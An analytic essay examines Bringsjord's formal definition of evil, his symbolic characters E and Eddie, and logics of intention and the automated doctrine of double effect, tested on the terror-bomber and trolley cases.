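A sadist who chooses a victim, wants him to suffer, knows that this is wrong and thinks the suffering is good seems to fit the definition easily. Another sadist might say, "I know it's terrible for him, and I don't think that's good at all. I just enjoy it." His reasons are coherent and he knows that he is doing wrong, but he fails the third clause because he regards only his own pleasure as good. To include him, Bringsjord would have to count wanting something as a way of regarding it as good.

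Weakness of will creates a similar gap. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) reports that the group has used a version of its logic to formalise *akrasia*, in which a person gives in to the temptation to violate his own moral principles. The akratic agent knows he is doing wrong but doesn't think the harm is good, so the definition doesn't count him as evil. That seems right for someone who snaps at his children, but less so for someone who gives in to a temptation to kill.

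The definition doesn't count the hired killer as evil, because a client prompted him. He could murder fifty people for money and never satisfy the first clause, though each of his clients might. The same would be true of an official who organises a massacre on orders. The killer may have gone into this business unprompted, but he was not yet planning to harm anyone in particular, and the definition doesn't specify how detailed a plan has to be.

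The self-deceived parent matters most, because he is the kind of person Peck wrote about. Suppose a father gives his grieving son the gun with which the boy's brother killed himself, and tells himself that it's a sensible present for a boy of that age. The gift was his own idea and it was wrong, and he can't defend his reasons once anyone asks about the brother. He seems to be the kind of person for whom Bringsjord included incoherent reasons in the third clause.

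However, he also has to satisfy the second clause, and he doesn't appear to hope for any harm. The definition covers him only if he has a hope that he hides from himself. Peck might well have said he has one, but a psychiatrist who attributes hidden hopes to people needs some way to tell when the attribution is wrong. Edward Hart, the self-deceived professor in BRUTUS, is easier to classify because his plan to make Striver fail is written in the program's data.

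A definition of evil that starts from plans and actions deals poorly with people who merely enjoy others' suffering. A bystander might watch a stranger drown and enjoy it. If he could not have helped, he has done nothing wrong, and the definition doesn't apply to him, however vile his pleasure is. If he could have thrown a rope but decided not to so that he could watch, the decision might count as a plan.

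The most serious counterexample is the fanatic who bombs a crowded market because his creed tells him that the people in it deserve to die. His reasons are consistent, and he thinks the harm is both good and right, so he doesn't know that it's wrong. Yet many people would rank ideological murderers among the most evil people. Bringsjord could reply that such creeds always turn out to be incoherent under examination, but this is optimistic, since a false and horrible premise can have consistent consequences.

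### Harm, motive and pleasure

Philosophers disagree about some of the same cases. Todd Calder would count the hired killer's murders as evil, since the killer wants his victims dead for an unworthy goal, his fee. Hillel Steiner requires the wrongdoer to take pleasure in the wrong, so a killer who feels nothing while he works isn't doing evil by Steiner's definition. Bringsjord's definition doesn't mention pleasure, which makes it easier to implement, because a programmer can write a formula that represents harm as good but has no obvious way to make a program enjoy harm.

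Claudia Card holds that evil requires harm but no particular motive. On her view, the man who puts sugar in his neighbour's tea has done no evil, because the neighbour was not harmed, but Bringsjord still calls him evil. They disagree less than it seems, because Card is mainly concerned with the evils people suffer, while Bringsjord asks what makes a person evil.

In *A Theory of Evil*, McGinn defines evil as "the intentional destruction of the good". By destruction he means causing something to cease to exist, whether it is a person, an animal, an artefact, a state of mind or a part of nature. A man who burned the only copy of a great symphony that nobody else knew about would be doing evil in McGinn's sense. He would not satisfy Bringsjord's second clause, because it is hard to name anyone he has considerably harmed. McGinn's basic formula also has nothing like Bringsjord's third clause,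 so a fanatic with a clear conscience can meet McGinn's definition.

The word "considerable" in the second clause excludes petty cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a broad concept of evil, which includes toothache and harmless lies, from a narrow one for deeds that seem too terrible to call merely wrong. Bringsjord clearly means the narrow one. A woman who plots to ruin a colleague's birthday may have a malicious intention, and may even think his disappointment is a good thing, but she isn't evil in this sense. A program would need a threshold for "considerable", and any number would be somewhat arbitrary, like the numbers for fear and anger in PARRY.

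Doing something evil is also different from being an evil person. Barry, in *Evil Actions, Evildoers, and Evil People*, recalls Dante's *Inferno*, where the worse the crime, the deeper in hell the sinner lies. Bringsjord's definition is similar, because one plan is enough to make someone evil. Feinberg instead suggested ranking character traits from virtuous to vicious, with evil people presumably at the bottom. A woman who tried to poison her rival at 20 and has regretted it for the 40 years since could rank quite high on Feinberg's scale. She would still be evil under Bringsjord's definition, as Scientific American words it, because she once had the plan and the hope.

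### How the team built E

Bringsjord and his team began building E by asking questions about an imaginary person, first about name, age and sex, then about beliefs and motives. The first version, from 2005, was simply a program whose answers to questions fitted the definition.

The team later gave E a body, which looks like a fairly young white man with short black hair and dark stubble. Bringsjord told Scientific American that it was a meaner version of Mr. Perry in the film *Dead Poets Society*, whom he called "a great example of evil". He wasn't entirely satisfied with the likeness.

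Mr. Perry is a strange model for this definition. He forbids his son to act and decides to send him to a military school, and the boy shoots himself. Nothing in the film suggests that the father, who is devastated, hoped for any harm. Like the parent who gives his son the gun, he may have terrible reasons, but he doesn't seem to satisfy the second clause. Bringsjord's examples of evil tend to be controlling, self-deceived parents, but his definition fits deliberate villains better.

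By the time of the article, the researchers had put E in its own virtual world and written an interview between E and an avatar of one of the researchers. They were working on a fourth generation, which would talk to users in limited English without slang, and hoped to finish it that year. The article doesn't describe the second and third generations separately, and it is unclear whether the fourth ever ran.

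### The gun

The interview uses a case from Peck's book, in which parents gave a boy the gun that his older brother had used to kill himself. The researchers changed the culprit. They programmed E to believe that it had given the boy the gun, and the avatar then asks E questions meant to bring out its reasons. E's argument is as follows:

1. The boy wanted a gun.
2. E had a gun.
3. Therefore E gave the boy the gun.

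The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. A theorem prover would also need a rule such as this one, where `x` can be anyone and `y` anything:

`Wants(x, y) ∧ Has(E, y) → Gives(E, x, y)`

With this rule, the third line follows by modus ponens, just as the umbrella agent derived that it should take its umbrella. But the rule describes an extremely generous agent, one that would also give its coat to a shivering stranger. Scientific American calls the interview surreal. It is unpleasant to imagine because everyone except E seems to notice that this gun killed the boy's brother.

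The researchers took the facts of the case from Peck, scripted the interview and gave E the belief. The argument is the only part that E may have derived for itself. Scientific American says that the researchers used "a degree of artificial intelligence" and that E attempts to produce a logical argument, which suggests that some program assembled the steps. But the article doesn't print E's formulas or the rule that connected them, so somebody may instead have written the answer in advance. Another run with a small change would have helped to settle this. If the boy had wanted a bicycle and E had owned one, a program that derived its answers should have explained the gift of a bicycle in the same way, without anyone writing a new reply.

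### Does E satisfy the definition?

The planted belief already causes trouble for the first clause. E believes that it gave the boy a gun, but it never planned to, and a belief about the past is not a plan. Imagine a man who wakes up with a false memory of stabbing someone. He may be horrified, or he may be oddly calm about it, but he hasn't planned a murder. Even inside the story, the boy's wish for a gun could count as prompting if he asked E for one. (Outside the story, the researchers prompted all of it.)

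The second clause requires a hope of considerable harm, but harm never appears in E's stated reasons. E may have stored a formula about harm, but if so, it played no part in this argument, since deleting it would leave all three lines unchanged.

The third clause provides the strongest case for calling E evil, but that case is also weak. E's reasons don't contradict each other; they leave out a premise, as people's reasons often do. Someone who says "I was thirsty, so I drank some water" has left out the belief that water relieves thirst, and nobody would call her incoherent. E's reasons could be called incoherent in the looser sense, because a boy's wish for a gun doesn't justify giving it to him. But then the fault lies in what E ignores, and a very naive person or a small child could give the same explanation. As for the other half of the clause, nothing in E's answer suggests that it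 believes the gift was wrong or the harm good.

The team presumably meant E's answer to be sincere, since Scientific American presents the questions as a way to find out E's logic. A truly evil character might hide its motives from an interviewer, which would suit a character from a book called *People of the Lie*. To do that, E would need one set of formulas to act on and another to recite when asked, and Scientific American doesn't mention a second set.

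So the published interview doesn't show that E satisfies the definition the team built it to satisfy. An audience will easily read malice into the interview anyway, much as the psychiatrist, despite his expertise, read defensiveness into PARRY's failed keyword search.

The researchers could have come closer with a few more formulas. Suppose E's store also contained these:

`Believes(E, Gives(E, boy, Gun) → Harm(boy))`

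`Believes(E, Wrong(Gives(E, boy, Gun)))`

`Believes(E, Good(Harm(boy)))`

If E had a rule to do whatever it believes will lead to something good, it could derive the gift from the harm. Deleting the third formula would then remove this reason for giving the gun. The second formula plays no part in choosing the act, but the third clause of the definition requires E to know that it is doing wrong. A charity worker could follow the same rule and differ from E only in what they believe is good. E would still need a plan, so the researchers would have to let it choose the gift rather than remember it.

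### Eddie and the teddy bear

The only fact about the boy's mind in E's argument is that he wanted a gun. A person who planned to hurt him with this gift would also think about what the gun meant to him. Bringsjord's group worked on this sort of reasoning with Eddie, a simulated four-year-old boy in the online world Second Life. They introduced Eddie in March 2008 at AGI-08, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis.

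Eddie takes a *false-belief test*, which psychologists use to find out whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. *Researchers create child AI simulation* (2008), an article in Rensselaer's student newspaper, The Polytechnic, describes the demonstration. Eddie stands at a table with two other characters, here called Mary and John. Mary puts a teddy bear in Box A while John watches. John leaves, Mary moves the bear to Box B, and John comes back. Someone asks Eddie where John will look for the bear.

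Eddie says Box B, as most children his age would. The researchers then change his program and run the test again, and this time he says Box A. According to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's announcement, procedures convert the English conversation into formal logic, and a theorem prover works on the result. The software then simulates the keystrokes a human player would use to control an avatar.

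The announcement doesn't say which formulas the researchers changed. The derivations that follow are a reconstruction. In the version that fails, Eddie could reason like this:

1. `In(bear, BoxB)`, because Eddie saw Mary put it there.
2. `Wants(John, bear)`.
3. `LooksIn(John, BoxB)`, by a rule that people look for a thing where it is.

In the version that passes, the derivation is longer:

1. `Sees(John, In(bear, BoxA))`, before he leaves.
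2. `Believes(John, In(bear, BoxA))`, by a rule that people believe what they see.
3. John doesn't see Mary move the bear.
4. `Believes(John, In(bear, BoxA))` is still true when he returns, by a rule that people keep a belief until they learn something that changes it.
5. `Wants(John, bear)`.
6. `LooksIn(John, BoxA)`, by a rule that people look for a thing where they believe it is.

The important change is from "where it is" to "where they believe it is". The researchers also had to remove the old rule, because in ordinary logic extra premises never cancel an earlier conclusion. If they had kept the old rule, Eddie could have derived that John would look in both boxes.

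Futurismic's *Second Life artificial intelligence passes basic cognitive test*, which describes a version with a gun and two suitcases, reports that some people were unimpressed because someone had to give Eddie a simple logical statement before he could pass. The complaint is fair if anyone thinks Eddie learned something, because the researchers edited his program between two runs, whereas a child gradually comes to understand false beliefs. It is less fair as a criticism of what Eddie does after the edit, since nobody has to tell him that John will look in Box A. If the rules are general, he should also give the right answer for other people and objects.

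Arkoudas and Bringsjord (2008), in *Toward Formalizing Common-Sense Psychology*, describe the logic behind this kind of reasoning. Their system represents events and their causes, and also what people see, believe and know, and they built it as an interactive theorem prover. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019), in *Logicist Computational Cognitive Modeling of Infinitary False Belief Tasks*, write that the group had modelled both passing and failing by around 2007. Among the facts they list for someone who passes is that the person believes that the one who left believes the object is in the first box. For Eddie, this would be:

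`Believes(Eddie, Believes(John, In(bear, BoxA)))`

Eddie himself believes that the bear is in Box B. The two beliefs don't conflict, because the second `Believes` keeps John's mistake separate from what Eddie takes to be true.

### What Eddie gets right when he gets it wrong

The first version of Eddie gives a wrong answer without breaking any rule of logic. Braüner (2020), in *Incorrect Responses in First-Order False-Belief Tests*, argues that the same is true of children who fail these tests. They usually name the place where the object really is, and Braüner shows that a child can derive this answer with valid rules by reasoning from his own point of view throughout. On this account, the child reasons well but misunderstands the task, as if asked where the object is.

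Braüner uses a *hybrid logic*, in which a formula can name the person from whose perspective something is true. To get the right answer, the reasoner takes John's perspective, works out what he would believe, and then returns to their own perspective with the result. Braüner compares this to chess players who imagine the board from the opponent's side. He points out that the rules of Arkoudas and Bringsjord don't explicitly represent this shift. In their system, one reasons about John from the outside, using general rules about seeing and believing.

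This difference matters for the kind of villain Bringsjord had in mind. Peck thought evil people can't see things from their victim's point of view. An agent like the improved Eddie could predict what a victim will believe without taking the victim's perspective, and could use the prediction to help or hurt him, though Eddie has no wish to do either.

Eddie also has no idea of what anyone else wants, beyond the one wish he needs. Bolander observes in *Seeing is Believing* that if Sally, who plays John's part in the usual version of the test, could work out other people's goals, she might suspect that Anne had moved the marble to keep it. The test assumes that nobody considers this. An agent can therefore pass it without being able to recognise a harmful intention, whereas PARRY's crude search for malice was at least an attempt to recognise one.

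Bolander (2016) compares programs for false-belief tasks and lists the Second Life character as able to attribute at most one level of belief. It can represent what John believes, but not what John believes Mary believes. This is enough to predict where John will look, but a schemer may need more. Suppose John secretly watches through the window as Mary moves the bear. He knows where it is and knows Mary thinks he doesn't, so he can pretend to be fooled. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu report that by 2019 their theorem prover could handle any number of levels. They also say that many of their college-level subjects have little trouble proving the right answer for any level.

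Bringsjord wanted to apply this work more widely, and told iTnews' *Child-like intelligence created in Second Life* that the team might build a demonstration in which a trainee negotiates with a synthetic terrorist who is holding a hostage and can reason about the trainee's mind. Speed was an obstacle because finding a proof gets harder as a character accumulates knowledge. iTnews reports that Eddie ran on Rensselaer's supercomputer, but the university's announcement says the *proposed* research would need it, so the original demonstration may have been much smaller.

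The fullest account of Eddie is probably the conference paper *Toward Cognitively Robust Synthetic Characters in Digital Environments*, by Bringsjord and six colleagues. The AGI-08 website also lists a video, slides and a transcript of the talk. The press reports give the two answers but leave out the formulas and don't connect Eddie's program to E's. In 2008 the university announced that the group's theory of mind would include definitions of lying, betrayal and evil, so E was an obvious place to use Eddie's kind of reasoning. However, the argument about the gun doesn't depend on that reasoning.

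### Arnie

Even less information is available about Arnie, the second character Bringsjord designed to fit his definition. In the abstract of his talk, Bringsjord calls him "a rather unsavory chap" who arguably makes the darker characters in the television series *24* look radiant. Arnie appears in the play *Calculi of Death*, among other places, and Bringsjord offered readers a version of it that was then unpublished and unperformed. The abstract doesn't say what Arnie does, what he believes or whether a program ever derived any of his lines. A playwright can give a character the reasons that were missing from E's interview, including a belief that harm is good. Writing a program that derives Arnie's actions from that belief would be a different achievement, and the abstract doesn't describe such a program.

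## Writing the intention to harm in logic

E's argument about the gun contains no intention to harm anybody. Adding one takes a single line, `Intends(E, Harm(boy))`, but that line has no effect until a logic specifies what follows from it. Logicians have worked on this since the 1980s, mostly with harmless agents in mind, such as patients going to the dentist. One of their main problems is how to distinguish harm that an agent aims at from harm that it only expects, and this problem is also central to any model of malice.

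### Two pilots and one bomb

Suppose a terror bomber and a tactical bomber fly identical raids. Each pilot knows that the bomb will destroy a munitions factory and kill the people in the houses next door, and it does. The terror bomber wants the residents dead to break the enemy's morale, while the tactical bomber wants the factory destroyed.

Bratman popularized this pair of pilots, although he calls the second one Strategic Bomber. According to Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, he drew on earlier cases by the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett. In a passage reproduced there, he says he is mainly interested in the "commonsense psychology" behind the moral principle, rather than the principle itself.

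On Bratman's account, an intention is a commitment within a plan, and it has three jobs. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, list them, and each one separates the two pilots:

- An intention poses a problem that the agent has to solve. The terror bomber has to work out when most of the residents will be at home. The tactical bomber has to work out how to hit the factory.
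- An intention rules out other intentions that conflict with it. The terror bomber can't also plan to drop leaflets that warn the residents to leave. The tactical bomber can, if the warning doesn't endanger the raid.
- An agent keeps track of whether it has succeeded, and tries again if it hasn't. If the factory burns down and the residents escape, the tactical bomber goes home satisfied, but the terror bomber has failed.

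A logic of intention has to capture these differences somehow, including what each pilot would do if something went wrong.

### How a simple logic convicts both pilots

Logicians often represent states of mind with *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things could be. Four are enough for the raid:

| World | Bomb falls | Factory gone | Residents die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
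| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes |

An agent believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible. Both pilots know what the bomb will do, so they consider only worlds 1 and 2 possible.

The simplest logic of intention works in the same way. Each pilot selects the worlds he is trying to bring about from those he considers possible, and he intends whatever is true in all the worlds he selects. The tactical bomber selects the worlds where the factory is gone, and the terror bomber selects the worlds where the residents die. In both cases this leaves only world 2, so the two pilots have the same intentions, and both intend the deaths.

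This logic therefore contains a general rule:

`Intends(a, p) ∧ Believes(a, p → q) → Intends(a, q)`

In some logics of intention, an agent intends everything it expects to be true if its intention is fulfilled. Under this rule, a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and expects it to hurt also intends the pain. He even intends the sun to rise tomorrow, because it rises in every world he considers possible. Logicians call this the *side-effect problem*.

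### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals

The best-known attempt to solve the problem is *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990), which defines intention in terms of belief, choice, action and time. In this theory, an agent chooses by selecting some of the worlds it considers possible, as the pilots did in the simple logic. Cohen and Levesque add the other requirements for intention in three steps.

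An *achievement goal* is something the agent chooses for later and believes is not yet the case:

`AGoal(a, p) = Chooses(a, Later(p)) ∧ Believes(a, ¬p)`

A *persistent goal* is an achievement goal that the agent doesn't give up too easily:

`PGoal(a, p) = AGoal(a, p) ∧ Before(Believes(a, p) ∨ Believes(a, Never(p)), ¬Chooses(a, Later(p)))`

`Before(x, y)` means that if `y` ever becomes true, `x` becomes true first. So the agent stops choosing `p` only after it comes to believe that `p` is true or that `p` will never be true.

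An *intention* to bring about `p` is a persistent goal to have done something that brings about `p`, in the right frame of mind:

`Intends(a, p) = PGoal(a, ∃e Done(a, [Believes(a, ∃e′ Happens(a, e′; p?)) ∧ ¬Chooses(a, ¬Happens(a, e; p?))]?; e; p?))`

Here `∃e` means "there is an event `e`", a semicolon means "and then", and a question mark means that the condition before it holds at that moment. If `p` is the death of the residents, the parts of the formula have these meanings for the terror bomber:

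- `PGoal(a, …)`: he won't abandon the project until he believes that he has carried it out or that he never will.
- `Done(a, …; e; p?)`: he does something himself, and the residents are dead afterwards. An earthquake that killed them wouldn't fulfil his intention.
- `Believes(a, ∃e′ Happens(a, e′; p?))`: just before he acts, he believes that he is about to do something that will kill them.
- `¬Chooses(a, ¬Happens(a, e; p?))`: he hasn't settled on worlds in which this particular act fails to kill them.

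The last two parts exclude cases where the agent causes the intended harm by accident. Creel and colleagues retell a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which a man drives to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated by his plan that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew caused his uncle's death, but not in the way he intended.

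The definition still has gaps. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, point out that people also drop an intention when it no longer serves any purpose. The terror bomber has no reason to kill anyone once the enemy has surrendered, so Herzig and Lorini add a clause for such cases. They also object that the definition requires no causal connection between the act and the result. A man who eats breakfast immediately before sunrise performs an act after which it is sunny, so he could count as intending to make it sunny.

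Another objection, by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, concerns Cohen and Levesque's similar definition of the intention to perform an action, which requires the agent to believe that it hasn't just performed that action. Under this definition, a pilot who drops two identical bombs in a row can't drop the second one intentionally. Creel and colleagues fix this by attaching an expected outcome to each action. Dropping the second bomb is then intentional because the pilot expects it to hit something that the first one missed.

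### Does persistence save the tactical bomber?

The tactical bomber *chooses* the deaths in Cohen and Levesque's sense, since the residents die in every world he has chosen. He avoids intending the deaths only if he isn't persistent about them. Suppose he hears over the radio that the residents have left. The terror bomber would ask where they went, but the tactical bomber stops choosing worlds in which they die, although he doesn't believe that they are dead or that nobody could ever kill them. He gives up too easily for their deaths to have been a persistent goal, so he never intended them.

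This test is sensible, and it matches Bratman's point about what each pilot would do if something went wrong. But `Before` concerns what actually happens later, and on most raids no such message arrives. The tactical bomber then keeps choosing worlds in which the residents die until he sees the houses burning and believes the residents are dead, so their deaths were a persistent goal after all.

Rao and Georgeff (1991) object in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* that Cohen and Levesque's theory can block the side effect only if the agent at some point stops believing that it will follow. Creel and colleagues, who keep most of the theory, also admit that it avoids side effects "for the wrong reasons".

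Herzig and Lorini seem to disagree, since they list the rule for side effects that the agent *always* expects among those that don't follow from their version of the definition. Both claims can be true, because a general rule fails if it has a single exception. For example, the tactical bomber might learn that the enemy has moved the factory, and turn back while the residents are still within reach. Under the definition, he would then have given up on the deaths too easily to have ever intended them. But his plan at take-off was the same whether or not this news arrived an hour later, so it seems wrong for the news to determine whether he intended to kill people when he took off.

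### Intention as a separate operator

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as basic instead of defining it. Their logic has three basic operators, for belief, goals and intention, and each has its own set of worlds. A world in this logic is a tree that branches wherever the agent has a choice, so worlds 1 and 2 become two branches of one tree. When a pilot commits himself to the raid, he rules out the branch where he doesn't drop the bomb.

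Each tree that the agent believes possible must contain a goal tree, and each goal tree must contain an intention tree. This prevents the agent from intending things it thinks it can't achieve. But the agent may also have goal and intention trees that match nothing it believes possible, and these solve the side-effect problem.

| Pilot | Worlds in his intentions | True in all of them |
|---|---|---|
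| Tactical bomber | 2 and 3 | The factory is gone |
| Terror bomber | 2 and 4 | The residents die |

The tactical bomber is certain that world 3, where the factory is gone and everyone survives, won't happen. But that world is still compatible with what he is trying to do, so he doesn't intend the deaths. This holds however firmly and however long he believes that the bomb will kill people, whereas Cohen and Levesque's theory was weak on this point. He can also use the belief in planning, as Rao and Georgeff's dental patient does by bringing a strong painkiller. The tactical bomber could pick an hour when most of the residents are out.

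The logic also includes different kinds of commitment. A *blindly committed* terror bomber keeps his intention until he believes that the residents are dead. A *single-minded* one also gives up if he stops believing that he can kill them, and an *open-minded* one gives up if their deaths stop being a goal of his, for instance after a surrender. According to one of the axioms, an agent that intends a basic action will attempt it, though the attempt may fail. `Intends` therefore has consequences for what the agent does.

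However, the solution also allows the terror bomber to count as innocent. He intends to break the enemy's morale and believes that he can do so only by killing people. This belief has the same form as the tactical bomber's belief that he can destroy the factory only by killing people, and Rao and Georgeff's logic doesn't derive an intention to kill from either belief. A programmer could therefore give the terror bomber intention worlds in which morale collapses and nobody dies. The logic can describe each pilot correctly, but only if somebody who already knows the pilots' plans chooses the worlds.

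### Sentences that are true in the same worlds

Suppose exactly 100 people live next to the factory, and the tactical bomber chooses a smaller bomb so that 90 of them will survive. He intends that 90 survive, but it would be unfair to say that he intends 10 to die. Rao and Georgeff's extra worlds don't capture this difference, because "90 survive" and "10 die" are true in exactly the same worlds.

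*Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) discusses a similar case. Treatment lowers a patient's risk of losing his teeth from 100 percent to 50 percent. He intends to have a 50 percent chance of saving his teeth, but he doesn't intend to have a 50 percent chance of losing them. In another example, a citizen intends to pay her taxes and knows that the monarch always spends them on ceremonies. Her taxes are paid in exactly the worlds where the monarch spends them on ceremonies, but she intends only to pay. A logic is *hyperintensional* if it can distinguish sentences that are true in the same worlds.

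Their idea is that an intention solves a problem about what to do. Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein had already proposed this in 2023, but they represented a problem as a way of dividing up the possible worlds. Two simple sentences that are true in the same worlds divide them in the same way, so the old difficulty returned. Khaitovich and Özgün instead treat problems as separate items in the model. The model specifies which sentences help to solve which problems and which problem the agent is working on. An agent intends `p` if both of these conditions hold:

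1. `p` is true in every world that fulfils the agent's intentions.
2. `p` is at least a partial solution to the problem that the agent is working on.

The proof that this works uses a model with only one possible world. Two sentences are true in it, and each solves a different problem. The agent is working on only one of the problems, so it intends only the sentence that solves that problem.

The proof fits the two bombers well, although it doesn't mention them. Let one sentence be "the factory is gone" and the other "the residents die". An agent working on how to stop munitions production is the tactical bomber. If it works on how to kill the residents instead, it becomes the terror bomber, with no other change needed in the model. The logic also keeps some rules that a rational agent should follow. For example, no agent intends both `p` and `¬p`, and an agent that intends `p` and intends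 `q` also intends both together.

Unfortunately, in Khaitovich and Özgün's model, a tactical bomber who tries to spare the residents can end up intending their deaths, while a callous one who never thinks about them does not. This happens because a sentence helps to solve a problem whenever its negation does. A bomber might spend a week looking for a way to destroy the factory *and* spare the residents, not find one, and fly anyway. Sparing them was part of his problem, so killing them also counts as a partial solution. Since they also die in every world that fulfils his intentions, the model counts their deaths as intended.

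Khaitovich and Özgün could reply that by the time he takes off, he is working on a narrower problem that no longer includes the residents. That may be true, but the model can't show it, because someone has to enter the problem into it by hand.

### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Bringsjord's group took a different approach. Their *deontic cognitive event calculus* has no possible worlds. It adds operators for states of mind and for obligation to the event calculus, an older system for reasoning about which events happen and what changes as a result. Each operator includes a time, so the terror bomber's intention could look like this:

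`Intends(pilot, now, Holds(Dead(residents), later))`

The operators get their meaning from rules of inference. For example, an agent knows what it perceives and believes what it knows. If one agent tells another something, the hearer believes that the speaker believes it. None of the rules in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* leads from an intention and a belief about its consequences to a further intention. The side-effect problem therefore does not arise for the tactical bomber, but only because such a rule is missing. No rule leads from an intended end to the means either, so the terror bomber's intention to use the means cannot be derived from his intended end.

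The group's theorem prover, ShadowProver, must not swap two names for the same thing inside a belief, as ordinary logic would with Hesperus and Phosphorus, both names for Venus. To prevent this, it replaces each formula about a state of mind with a single opaque symbol before calling an ordinary prover. It alternates between running that prover and applying the rules for states of mind. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) argue that logics for ethics need their own methods of proof, and sketch an algorithm for part of the task.

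### Double effect as a program

In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used the calculus to automate the doctrine of double effect. An action complies with the doctrine if it meets these conditions:

- **F1.** The action isn't forbidden.
- **F2.** The good effects outweigh the bad ones by more than a set amount.
- **F3a.** The agent intends at least one of the good effects.
- **F3b.** The agent intends none of the bad effects.
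- **F4.** The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- **F5.** If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act in this way.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left F5 for future work because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, so their program checks only F1 to F4.

The program receives background formulas about how the world works and what the agent knows, believes and ought to do. It also receives the situation, the agent, the action, the time and a limit on how far ahead to look. A separate function assigns a value to each effect. The program simulates the events to calculate F2, and the prover searches for proofs relevant to the other conditions.

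F1 is satisfied if there is no proof that the agent ought to refrain, and F3b is satisfied if there is no proof that it intends a bad effect. An agent therefore passes F3b automatically if nobody has entered its intentions. The search for a proof may also never end, so a prover that has found none after an hour might still find one later.

F4 required a definition of "means". Roughly, one effect is a means to another if deleting every formula that mentions the things involved in the first effect stops the second from happening. For example, if someone throws a stone at a window, deleting the formulas that mention the stone leaves the window unbroken. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the definition isn't perfect. If someone hits the window with a bat, the window is involved in the first effect too, so the test also deletes the formulas that mention the window, which is a tenuous way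 to determine why it broke.

The program was tested on two trolley cases. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people on track 1. In the first case, the agent can switch the trolley to track 2, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley, which will kill him and stop the trolley. Each death has a value of −1 and the threshold for F2 is 0.5, so saving two people while killing one satisfies F2.

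The background includes a hand-entered formula stating that the agent ought to save the two people. The other premises are that the agent knows its situation and believes it has this obligation. From these premises, the prover derives that the agent intends both people to survive. The prover finds no proof that the agent intends the third person to die, even when the agent pushes him to his death.

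| | Switching the trolley | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Background formulas | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 seconds | 0.602 seconds |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 seconds | 0.801 seconds |
| F1, F3a and F3b (0.57 seconds for both cases together) | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| F4 | Satisfied (0.49 seconds) | Not satisfied (0.055 seconds) |

Only F4 distinguishes the two cases. Without the third person, switching the trolley would still save the other two, but saving them by pushing someone would be impossible.

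### Which condition the terror bomber fails

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord didn't test the program on bombers, but their conditions are easy to apply by hand. We assume that the raid isn't forbidden and does enough good to satisfy F2.

In the terror bomber's background, the bomb will kill the residents and their deaths will break the enemy's morale. He satisfies F3a because he intends to break morale, which is a good effect from his side's point of view. But if one deletes every formula that mentions the residents, morale no longer collapses. Their deaths are therefore a means, so he fails F4, as does the agent who pushes the man.

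The terror bomber also fails F3b if his store contains an intention to kill the residents. The prover can't derive that intention from his intention to break morale, so somebody has to enter it. *Plans and their Accomplishment* argues that "as an end or as a means" belongs in an account of intention, and that double effect should require only that the agent not intend the harm. With such an account, F3b would be enough to rule out the terror bomber. The calculus doesn't have one, so it needs F4 to rule him out.

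The tactical bomber passes F4 if his background contains only the factory, the bomb and the residents, because the factory would be destroyed even if nobody lived there. But both pilots drop the same bomb in the same war, so if the deaths break morale when the terror bomber causes them, they also break it when the tactical bomber does. F4 covers every good effect of the action, including those the agent doesn't care about. So if the background includes the effect on morale, the deaths count as a means to something the tactical bomber never aimed at, and he fails F4 too.

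| Condition | Terror bomber | Tactical bomber |
|---|---|---|
| F3a | Passes | Passes |
| F3b | Fails only if someone has entered his intention to kill | Passes |
| F4, if only the terror bomber's background mentions morale | Fails | Passes |
| F4, if they share one background | Fails | Fails |

With a shared background, the program can separate the pilots only by F3b, and only because someone has specified what the terror bomber intends. F4 does not separate them because it tests what causes what in the world, whereas Bratman's distinction concerns the agent's plan.

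Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch a version for planning programs that is closer to Bratman's account. A planning program chooses a sequence of actions, each of which has preconditions and adds new facts. An effect is a means to a result if some action in the plan has that effect as a precondition and a later action adds the result. Suppose the terror bomber plans to drop the bomb, broadcast the number of dead and then demand surrender. The broadcast requires deaths and comes before the surrender, so the deaths are a means. The tactical bomber plans to drop the bomb and then send in troops once the factory is destroyed, and no action in his plan requires anyone to be dead.

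This version distinguishes the pilots even in the same war, but it could still miss a slightly different terror bomber. If he expects the deaths to break morale without a broadcast, dropping the bomb is the last action in his plan, so no later action has the deaths as a precondition.

### What gloating adds

The terror bomber has a harmful intention but not a malicious one, since he would leave the residents alone if the enemy surrendered. Suppose a third pilot hates the residents and bombs their houses because he wants them dead. He and the terror bomber both intend the deaths, and both fail F3b once someone has entered that intention, so the conditions don't distinguish between them. F5 might have, because the hateful bomber is glad of the opportunity, but it is the one condition the program leaves out.

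Emotions are a more promising place to look for the difference. Carole Adam, Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin developed a logical formalisation of emotions, and one of these is gloating, which is pleasure at somebody else's misfortune. The following is a simplified sketch of how gloating might look in logic, and the formulas are not theirs. An agent `a` gloats over `b` if:

1. `Believes(a, Harm(b))`
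2. `Believes(a, Wants(b, ¬Harm(b)))`
3. `Wants(a, Harm(b))`

If the third formula is `Wants(a, ¬Harm(b))` instead, `a` feels sorry for `b`. So two agents can have the same beliefs about a victim and differ only in what they want for him.

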